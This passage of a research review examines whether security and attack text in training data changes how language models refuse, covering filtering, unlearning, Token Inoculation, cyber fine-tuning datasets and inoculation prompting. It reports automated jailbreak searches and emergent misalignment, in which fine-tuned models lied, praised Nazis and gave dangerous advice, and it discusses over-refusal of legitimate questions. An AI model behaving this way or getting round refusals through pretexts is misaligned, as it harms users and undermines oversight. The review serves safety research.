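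The task was also easier than a security assistant's. The model was supposed to refuse every medical question, so it only had to recognize that a question was medical. A security assistant has to help with some requests and refuse others on the same subject.

### Recognising a subject but not its parts

Rathi and Radford also found that a model can represent text as medical even if it has very little medical knowledge. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' activations to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew.

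Token-filtered models are less able to tell one part of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered models, and also worse than probes on the document-filtered models. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

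By analogy, a model trained without security text might recognise that a request concerns security but have trouble telling attack from defence. This is an inference, since nobody ran the test on security. The distinction may be harder to draw in security than between medical subfields, because neurology and infectious disease have largely different vocabularies, while an intruder and an incident responder can ask about persistence in the same words. But the subfield test used only models with 61 million parameters. The gap in recognising medicine as a whole narrowed as models got larger, and the gap in telling subfields apart might too.

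A model pretrained without technical security text might also rely more on a user's stated purpose. The filter would leave most ordinary sentences about courses, jobs and permission in the corpus. The model would then understand "I'm studying for an exam" much better than the technique that follows it, and would have little else to judge the request by. Removing security text could therefore make a pretext more effective. The medical experiments can't show whether this happens, because their prompts did not vary the stated purpose.

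### Removing toxic text makes it harder to recognise

Studies of toxic language suggest the opposite of the medical refusal experiment. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered corpora. In the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, and removed those above different thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it could distinguish the two.

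The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxic text. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at recognising it. All the models had the same fine-tuning on this task, so a weakness from pretraining survived it. This is relevant to the third link of the causal chain, survival through post-training.

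Filtering also leaves less text to train on, which could explain some of the decline but not the whole pattern. On unrelated question-answering tests, removing the most toxic 14% of the data lowered the average score by 1.2%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%. The effects on recognizing toxic text may be small, though. When the team removed whole sources from a different corpus, removing a collection of web pages with a relatively high share of toxic text lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 90.3 on one toxicity test and from 84.1 to 82.5 on the hardest test.

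Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided shrinking the dataset by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, and increased the share of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity, and probes read toxicity from their activations more accurately, by about one point on average.

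The models trained with 4chan text also produced more toxic output at first, but correction worked better on them. The table compares models whose training data contained 0% and 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
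| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Here the researchers steered the models away from toxicity. Weak steering is the fairest comparison, because it left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more than the clean model's. The benefit under steering also peaked at 10% 4chan text, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again.

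Li's team also tested the models on requests for harmful content, using an attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

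### Why medicine and toxicity gave different results

Rathi and Radford explain the difference by what the model has to recognise. To refuse medical questions, a model trained with token removal only has to distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. That isn't enough to recognise toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has seen most of the words in an insult, just not used that way, so it needs examples of the toxic use.

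Their own results partly support this explanation. Token removal, which hides medical words from the model, improved refusals, while loss masking, which lets the model read them, did not. The subfield test also fits. A model can't use unfamiliarity to tell neurology from infectious disease if all of medicine is unfamiliar to it. A document-filtered model still learns from stray medical passages, so it should have less trouble telling them apart, and it did.

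The explanation doesn't account for how badly document filtering did in the refusal experiment. A document-filtered model has had much less practice with medical words than an unfiltered one, so unfamiliarity should have helped it a little, or at least done no harm. Instead it was worse at telling which prompts to refuse. Probes could still find medical content in its activations, so it didn't lack the information. The problem seems to have arisen between recognising the subject and refusing, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate inside chat models. The model did better with a single refusal token, which suggests that learning to write refusals in prose was part of the problem.

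O'Brien's team propose a different distinction, between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. A propensity, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise facts, and a model can develop it from many kinds of text. The team suspect that bad examples help a model resist bad propensities, but that this doesn't apply to knowledge. As further evidence, they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, which had filtered harmful text more broadly. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

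The team call this speculation, and it doesn't account for the ability to recognise toxic text, which Longpre and colleagues measured. That ability is neither a store of precise facts nor a tendency to misbehave. Rathi and Radford's explanation covers it better. Testing either idea properly would require filtering medical and toxic text from the same corpus by the same method and giving the models the same refusal training, which none of these teams did.

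Security has something in common with both subjects. Knowledge of how to exploit a particular flaw is precise, and a filter could probably remove much of it, as with biology and medicine. Deciding whether someone should get help with an exploit is more like recognising toxicity, because legitimate and malicious requests use the same technical words in different ways. Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where developers care most about how the model behaves towards users.

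If the comparison with toxicity holds, attack techniques in the training corpus could make models better at judging security requests, provided that the corpus shows both legitimate and malicious uses. If nearly all the techniques appeared as coursework, a model would learn little about telling the two apart.

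## Attempts to hold back security knowledge in particular

Security knowledge is harder to isolate than the subjects in most filtering experiments. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats, and Rathi and Radford removed text about medicine. Few people need either subject to write a web page or run a server, but programmers need a good deal of what attackers know. For example, a buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Attackers use overflows to take control of programs, and programmers study them to prevent them.

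In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored sentences about security by how hazardous they were. They defined the hazardous end of the scale with sentences that matched a list of "practical" terms. The list includes attack tools such as Metasploit, but it also overlaps with ordinary programming vocabulary. It includes "printf" and "malloc", which C programs use to print text and reserve memory, and "mov", the assembly instruction that copies a value.

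### A filter on security papers

One known experiment has left security text out of pretraining, though not the kind that teaches people to hack. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and research papers. It set aside 40 million tokens of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, along with equally small collections on virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It then compared a model trained on everything with models trained without some of these collections.

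The main aim was to find a cheaper substitute for filtering. The team gave a model a small extra module for each special subject and trained it so that text on a subject mostly changed that subject's module. A developer can switch the security module off for the public and on for approved users, which avoids training two models. When all the training data was labelled, this worked about as well as filtering.

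Filtering did much worse when labels were missing. The team measured how much of its training the unfiltered model needed to predict text on the removed subjects as well as the tested model did. When half of the training text had no subject label, the figure for a filtered model averaged 85% over the four subjects, so the filter had removed little knowledge of them. The modular model did better, at 60%. Missing labels are a realistic problem in security, where the RedSage and Primus classifiers disagreed widely.

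The filter also applied only to the special collections. The remaining data included 13.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. If security makes up the same share of that corpus as of FineWeb (0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the classifier), about 13 to 80 million tokens of security web pages stayed in. The papers that the team removed were also very different from hacking tutorials. The team's sample sentence from the security collection defines the success rate of attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify something.

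The team measured only how well the models predicted text. They write that they don't know how either method interacts with post-training, and that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. No known study has filtered security tutorials out of pretraining and then tested what the model refuses.

### The WMDP-Cyber benchmark

Most attempts to hold back security knowledge try to make a finished model forget it, a process researchers call unlearning. They usually target the security part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark whose biology questions O'Brien's team used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this part, called WMDP-Cyber, as a set of 2,225 four-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, gives the number as 1,987.

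The questions follow the stages of an attack. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target. The largest group, 1,455 questions, covers finding flaws and preparing to exploit them. Li's team consider this the hardest stage and the one where language models might help most. Others cover breaking in and keeping control of a machine afterwards, and 295 test background knowledge.

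Li's team chose questions about the components of an attack so that nobody could learn to carry one out from the benchmark. They tried to pick components used mainly for offense, but 1,090 of the questions require the model to interpret assembly code, source code or network packets, which people who debug software or maintain networks also do in their jobs.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked a sample of 128 questions by hand and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. These included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and what compresses files. Given the sample size, the share in the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. Other raters might also classify some of the questions differently.

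Because of these questions, a model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge should score above 25%, the score expected from guessing. It should still answer a question about changing file permissions correctly, for example. Researchers often treat 25% as complete success, but a model that falls that far has probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge too. Easley and Farquhar calculated the expected score starting from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that scores 58%. With 25% of the 108 dangerous questions right and 58% of the other 20, the score is (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128, or about 30%. With all 20 right, it is 37%.

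### What unlearning costs

Li's team developed an unlearning method called CUT and applied it to biology and security together. They collected security text by searching GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firewall bypass". A language model then rated each passage, and the team kept those with detailed instructions for offensive work. The rating prompt covered technical content but not the author's purpose, so course material could qualify as easily as a criminal's notes.

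CUT then works as follows:

1. The researchers give the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. They repeat this for other topics.
2. They train the model so that its activations on the offensive text shift in one of these novice directions.
3. At the same time, they penalise any change in its activations on Wikipedia text, to protect the rest of its knowledge.

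The table gives the results for two open models. The last three columns come from MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, including computer security and college computer science.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9% | 63% | 50% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 24.9% | 50% | 47% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 45.8% | 84% | 67% | 72.9% |
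| Yi-34B after CUT | 29.2% | 46% | 52% | 69.0% |

CUT lowered Yi-34B's score on MMLU's introductory computer security questions by 38 points, more than twice the drop on WMDP-Cyber. Li's team say CUT removes too much. They blame the Wikipedia text, which gives the method no information about which security knowledge to keep. They had also collected text on operating systems, databases and web development for that purpose, but CUT worked better without it.

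Most of this damage doesn't show up in the overall MMLU score, because computer security is only one of 57 subjects. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports lowering Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 43.10% to 26.47% while reducing its MMLU score by less than one point. The model's score on MMLU's computer security questions could still have fallen by much more.

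None of these studies measured whether the model could still write code after unlearning security knowledge. Yi-34B's 15-point drop in college computer science suggests that it might have become worse at programming, but multiple-choice questions are a poor test of programming, and some of the drop could come from unlearning biology at the same time.

Easley and Farquhar got a better trade-off by training a model to process a request for offensive knowledge as if it were a request for something harmless. Gemma's WMDP-Cyber score fell from 58% to 37%, the top of their target range, and its performance on general computing questions barely changed. They describe this as having no effect on harmless coding knowledge, but the questions came from text that Li's team collected on subjects such as databases and web development, which are not closely related to what a defender needs to know. They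 tested code writing in a separate experiment on hidden triggers, but not after unlearning.

Unlearning is also easy to reverse if users can retrain the model. When Li's team fine-tuned an unlearned model on security text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. Easley and Farquhar likewise warn that their method may stop the model from expressing the knowledge without removing it.

A model that has unlearned a subject doesn't necessarily refuse questions about it. Li's team asked Yi-34B for help with an exploit for Apple's Safari browser, in a prompt that gave espionage as the purpose. The original model refused until an automated search found a string of characters that made it answer. The unlearned model produced gibberish even after a much longer search. Gibberish protects against misuse, but it doesn't show whether the model can still identify espionage as a bad reason for the request.

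### Keeping the knowledge and training the refusal

Lee and colleagues argue that a developer should leave dangerous knowledge in the model and teach it when to hold back. In their method, Token Inoculation, they first continue a model's pretraining on text in which a special marker token comes before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions that come with the marker and refuse the same questions without it. Users never get the marker, so the model should refuse their hazardous questions.

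Token Inoculation was developed on biology. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given ordinary refusal training, which targeted only hazardous questions, also refused 97 of 166 general virology questions, while the Token Inoculation model refused 33. However, the Token Inoculation model correctly answered 17.9% of the hazardous questions, compared with 1.9% for the model with ordinary refusal training, so some of the improvement came with weaker protection.

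Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowing the hazardous answers helps a model refuse more precisely. They varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100% and kept the refusal examples the same. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing the hazardous questions without refusing the virology ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). This agrees with the toxicity experiments, in which exposure to bad text helped models recognise it, but not with Rathi and Radford's refusal test on medicine.

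The marker experiment also bears on the causal claim about framing. In one comparison, the team left the marker out of the continued pretraining but fine-tuned the model in the same way. That model answered 36.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, about twice as many as the model trained with the full method. A label attached to text before fine-tuning can therefore affect what a model later withholds. However, this comparison was in biology, and an artificial token that always means the same thing is much easier to learn from than the varied and often insincere wording on a hacking site.

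For security, Lee's team had to add 4,173 documents of ordinary security text and about 3,000 harmless security questions to the training data, while the biology version needed nothing similar. Harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise refuse too much. With these additions, Token Inoculation kept more knowledge of computer security than the alternatives did at the same level of protection. As in the unlearning studies, the team measured this with multiple-choice questions and did not test whether the model could still program.

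### What Anthropic left out of training

Commercial developers have said little about holding back security knowledge during training. The clearest statement concerns Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, soon after restricting access to its more capable Mythos model. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate quotes the company as saying it had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Bathgate could not remember another developer deliberately weakening a leading model like this. In the statement, Anthropic does not specify whether it filtered text, used unlearning or did something else, or how well it worked. The company reported that Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering than the previous version, so the attempt did not prevent progress there.

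Anthropic describes a more modest approach for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It says it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and, as with Sonnet 5, attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the model's weakness at writing exploits as an intended result of this choice.

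The system card for Opus 5 compares it with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tests. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model looks for flaws in open-source programs and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, the model is given crashes in an old version of the browser and tries to write a working exploit. ExploitBench is a similar test that uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CyScenarioBench tests multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what they refuse.

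| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, working exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results support this. The Firefox test is weaker evidence about finding flaws, because the model starts from crashes that someone else found. The gap in exploitation also varies between the tests. Opus 5 produced about a third as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, but three quarters as many on ExploitBench.

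Opus 5 was not deliberately trained on security tasks, but it scored 52.4% on the Firefox exploits, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, and 99 on ExploitBench, compared with 2. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a model can learn much of what it needs to attack software by getting better at programming, and a developer who wanted to prevent this would have to give up some of the improvement in programming.

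These numbers don't measure how much Anthropic's choice held Opus 5 back. Measuring that would require a second Opus 5, identical except for training on security tasks. Mythos 5 is not a substitute because it is generally more capable and might write better exploits for that reason alone.

Leaving out security tasks is also different from filtering web text. Security tasks are exercises that a developer sets during training, such as breaking into a test machine. A model trained without them may still have been trained on thousands of pages about how to do them. Anthropic describes Opus 5's data in the same general terms as Fable 5.1's, so Opus 5's data may well include as many hacking tutorials as Mythos 5's.

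## Experiments that add security text to a model's training

Researchers can train an existing model further on security material, instead of filtering a pretraining corpus, and compare the model's safety before and after. In the main experiment of this kind, the models became much easier to misuse. But models also refuse less often after training on arithmetic, so the security content may explain only part of the change.

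### CyberLLMInstruct

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduced a dataset of 54,928 instructions about computer security, each with a response. Some are benign, and the rest are "pseudo-malicious", meaning they explain how to carry out an attack in steps or in pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) but contain no working harmful code. Malware and phishing are the most common subjects.

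The team fine-tuned seven open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. They tried 275 automatically generated attacks on each model and scored its resistance from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. All seven became less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection, in which an attacker words the input to change the model's behavior, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

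These scores come from attacks based on a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The risks include leaking private data, giving false information and using too many computing resources, so the scores don't measure how often a model refuses security requests. A model that scores badly is easier to manipulate in general and probably also helps with more attacks, but how many more is unknown.

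Fine-tuning also raised the models' scores on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, to as much as 92.5%. That top score is 74 correct answers on the 80-question version, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 85% and 97%. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Some models scored near 5% before fine-tuning, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the scoring often failed to find an answer in their output. In Suryanto and colleagues' tests, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model with no security training scored 82.8% on the 500-question version.

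The experiment had no control group trained on harmless data. CyberLLMInstruct acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the benign and malicious examples.

### Adding warnings to the examples

In a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tested whether the presentation of the examples matters. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 reword every pair in the dataset, with instructions to keep the technical content. The model added warnings about misuse, statements about the law and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders use the information. Many commercial models had refused to do this rewriting.

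The researchers fine-tuned four models on the original examples and, separately, on the reworded ones, with three passes through the data each time. They tested the resulting models with garak, an open-source tool designed to make models misbehave, using 14,395 test cases. The table gives the percentage of tests that Mistral 7B failed in four of the seven categories.

| Category | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | Reworded examples |
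|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, including jailbreaks | 9.1 | 68.7 | 6.3 |
| Toxic text and malware | 12.4 | 71.8 | 11.9 |
| Malicious requests, profanity and slurs | 8.9 | 50.1 | 5.4 |
| Misinformation | 16.0 | 74.6 | 20.8 |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Rewording the examples prevented nearly all of the damage, and in most categories, though not misinformation, the models ended up slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

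ElZemity's team added educational context, warnings and legal statements to the reworded examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models trained on these examples were safer, which appears to contradict the idea that educational framing makes a model more permissive. But the warnings could have made the models more cautious while the educational context made them less cautious.

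The tests also did not vary the user's stated purpose. A model that has learned to describe attacks alongside explanations of how to defend against them might refuse a request for malware that gives no reason but comply when the user says it is for a course.

The reworded examples may also have made the models refuse too much. Mistral 7B took 69 minutes to complete the tests before fine-tuning, 112 after training on the original examples, and 65 after training on the reworded ones. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the longer time to the fine-tuned model writing detailed answers where the original gave quick rejections. By the same reasoning, the model trained on reworded examples was probably giving quick rejections again. The researchers say it kept its detailed analysis, but in their results section they report only failure rates and running times, and don't measure how well the model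 helps with legitimate security work.

### Harmless training also weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several examples. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful responses after training on general-purpose instructions, and Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that training on grade-school mathematics also weakened the Llama model's safety. The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model learned earlier.

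Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much harmful examples add to this loss. They first trained Llama 2 7B to be safe, using 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on arithmetic problems, Python programming or film reviews to label as positive or negative. In a second set of runs, harmful requests and answers made up 10% of the data. The table shows how often the resulting models gave unsafe responses to harmful requests.

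| Fine-tuning task | Harmless data only | With 10% harmful data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.0% | 76.7% | 10.7 points |
| Programming | 46.4% | 86.9% | 40.5 points |
| Film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% | 72.1 points |

The effect of the harmful examples looks small compared with that of arithmetic data and very large compared with that of film reviews. Any estimate of how much damage security content does therefore depends heavily on which harmless dataset the researcher chooses for comparison.

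CyberLLMInstruct probably has more in common with the arithmetic and programming data than with the film reviews, since its responses explain procedures in steps. Fraser's team also cite He and colleagues (2024), who found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats do the most damage to safety. Security tutorials are full of numbered steps, so their layout alone could weaken refusals. But CyberLLMInstruct also trains models to comply with malicious instructions, and Alssum's results suggest that this adds to the loss of safety regardless of what else the data contains. Its harmful content therefore probably causes some of the loss, though the published numbers don't show how much. Subtracting Alssum's figures from those of CyberLLMInstruct wouldn't isolate that share, because the two teams used different models and tests.

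A simpler explanation for the success of the reworded examples may be that the warnings worked as extra safety training, without changing what the model had learned about the legitimacy of attack techniques. ElZemity's team put warnings in tens of thousands of examples. Alssum and colleagues mixed only 50 of the original safety examples into the arithmetic data with 10% harmful examples, and used a method that also keeps the model's outputs on those 50 close to what they were before. Unsafe responses fell from 76.7% to 3.5%.

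Some of these studies may have started from base models. Fraser and colleagues describe their two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the base versions. CyberLLMInstruct's references also link to base versions of several models. If the researchers used those versions, the models had no refusal training to lose, and part of the change came from learning to follow instructions. Alssum's experiment doesn't have this problem, because the team did the safety training themselves.

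### A control group for security content

To measure the effect of security content, researchers would need to start with one safety-trained model and fine-tune copies of it on different datasets:

- step-by-step instructions on a harmless technical subject, such as setting up a mail server
- defensive security, such as reading logs and fixing flaws
- attack techniques with no stated purpose
- the same attack techniques with educational or defensive framing

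The datasets should have the same number of examples, and the responses should be similar in length, layout and style. Fraser's team found that style matters because a model loses much less safety when it trains on its own answers than on human-written answers to the same questions. Having one model write the responses for all four datasets would remove most of the difference in style.

Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful security requests. It refuses 50% after training on text about mail servers, or 30% if it is trained instead on text about attack techniques. The attack text lowers refusals by 60 points, but the mail server text lowers them by 40, so the attack techniques themselves account for 20. Comparing the last two datasets would show whether framing makes that 20-point loss larger or smaller.

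The test should also include legitimate security requests and harmful requests on other subjects. If the model trained on attack techniques also becomes more willing to help with fraud, the training has probably weakened its refusals in general. If its behavior changes only on security requests, the training has probably affected how it treats that subject.

Each version would need several training runs because results vary with the random seed. Fraser's team repeated their fine-tuning five times with different seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the instructions. An effect of a few percentage points in a single run would therefore be weak evidence. ElZemity's team plan to compare different types of security data, which would cover part of this design.

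### Security text before refusal training

Even a well-controlled experiment that trains a finished model on security text would be weak evidence about the effect of such text in pretraining. In the experiment, the model sees the security text after its refusal training, so the text can overwrite what it learned. Pretraining comes before refusal training, so security text there could only affect how the model later learns to refuse.

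Security text makes up less than 1% of a general web corpus, whereas all of CyberLLMInstruct is about security. The dataset also consists of instructions and responses, so it directly trains the model to comply. A web tutorial trains the model to predict tutorials, which is less closely related to how an assistant should answer a stranger.

Security models built from base models are a better comparison, because their developers add the security text before teaching the model to behave as an assistant. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct this way from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested it on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark covering many kinds of harm, and it refused or answered safely 92% of the time. They say this was significantly better than Meta's chat version of the same model. Adding the safety classifier Llama Guard raised the figure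 to 99%.

Cisco's model trained on billions of tokens of security text and still refuses most harmful requests, even though Cisco did no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning. That counts against the idea that security text inevitably weakens refusals. But the comparison with Meta's model doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the two companies also used different post-training. Cisco's model has a built-in system prompt (a set of standing instructions), which the team found improved safety. The 92% covers harmful requests of all kinds, so the model might still be unusually willing to help with hacking.

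The other two models provide less evidence about refusals. Suryanto's team trained RedSage on security web pages and 266,180 conversations, 38,870 of them about offensive skills. They tested it on security questions and general abilities but not on refusals, and they mention the risk of misuse only as a limitation. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, September 2026) also focuses on accuracy. The team's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7% on security benchmarks, against 48.6% for the ordinary Qwen3 8B. They also ran a preliminary safety evaluation, but warn that it doesn't establish safety against attackers who adapt, use several turns or have tools.

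MiST's training data could affect how a model responds to a user's stated purpose. Its team had a model invent people who might ask about each source document, such as a student learning defensive security or a member of a red team (people an organisation employs to attack it as a test). The model then wrote conversations in which a security expert helps them. If the conversations mention these roles, they teach the model to associate a legitimate purpose with a helpful answer. An attacker who pretends to be a student might benefit, though testing this would require requests with true and false purposes.

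The MiST team also came close to running the experiment needed to test the causal claim. They trained one copy of Qwen3 8B's base model on security documents that another model had rewritten as textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions and answers. They trained a second copy on the original documents plus the Primus collection, then gave both copies the same fine-tuning. The copy trained on the rewritten text was more accurate on nearly all the security benchmarks. If both copies were trained on material from the same source documents and then tested for refusals, this procedure could show whether the way security text is presented affects what a model later refuses.

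## Experiments that keep the content and change its stated purpose

The closest thing to a comparison of attack techniques with and without an educational purpose comes from research on insecure code. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

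Dubiński, Betley and colleagues review these results in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) before adding new ones. The main test consists of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model grades the answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the researchers made the prompts resemble programming tasks.

Betley's team also trained two control models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing vulnerable examples for a course on secure coding. The reasons and wording varied across examples. Neither control model became broadly misaligned.

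Betley's team suggested that the same code can teach a model different things about the character it is playing, depending on the request. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program without telling them is probably malicious, while one that writes a flawed program for a teacher is doing what the teacher asked.

But the educational control changes two things. The user gives a good purpose and also asks for the flaw, so the assistant is no longer deceiving anyone. Another control, in which users request insecure code without giving a reason, would separate the two. Without it, the result can't show how much of the difference comes from the educational purpose.

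### How a prompt changes what a model learns

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the educational control into a general technique. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

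The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most where it predicts the training text badly. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely from the start, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. The instruction doesn't make capital letters likely, so the model learns to use them as a general habit.

The technique also worked on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example almost eliminated broad misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code. An instruction that mentioned that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked. A similar one that mentioned code but not errors did not, so the benefit depends on the instruction's meaning and not merely on the presence of extra text.

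Tan's team then tested whether such an instruction relies on something the model already knows. They trained a small Qwen model to speak German when its instructions called it Alice and Spanish when they called it Bob. They then trained it on German answers under the name Alice, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first step, the name Alice gave no protection, and the model spoke German as Bob too. In another version, with capital letters instead of German, the name Alice had a weaker effect than a direct instruction.

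This bears on the second link of the causal chain, the association between framing and legitimacy. If the educational requests work in the same way, as Tan's team believe, then GPT-4o already treated teaching as an innocent reason to write flawed code before the experimental fine-tuning. It could have learned that from the web or from its earlier post-training.

### Educational wording can bring the misalignment back

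Tan's team found that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as the models trained without the educational requests. When the researchers added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the instructions, the educational models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time. The sentence had no such effect on the original model.

Dubiński's team tested this more thoroughly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times with different random seeds. When asked the eight questions plainly, the models almost never gave misaligned answers. The team then put each question between a sentence about preparing class materials and a note that ended "This is for legitimate purposes only", and the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. When asked about gender roles in this form, one model replied that women belong in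 the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both versions of the questions.

GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, hardly showed the effect. Its educational version gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording. That wording closely copied the style of the training prompts, including a placeholder for the answer, so GPT-4.1 may have responded to the familiar format rather than to the idea of teaching. Tan's single sentence about a cybersecurity class is better evidence that the idea matters, although the sentence had only a small effect.

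Other experiments suggest that a prompt's resemblance to the training instruction often matters more than its meaning. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. They did so almost every time with the original instruction, and fairly often with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produce activations close to those of the training instruction. Comparing activations predicted this better than comparing the text alone.

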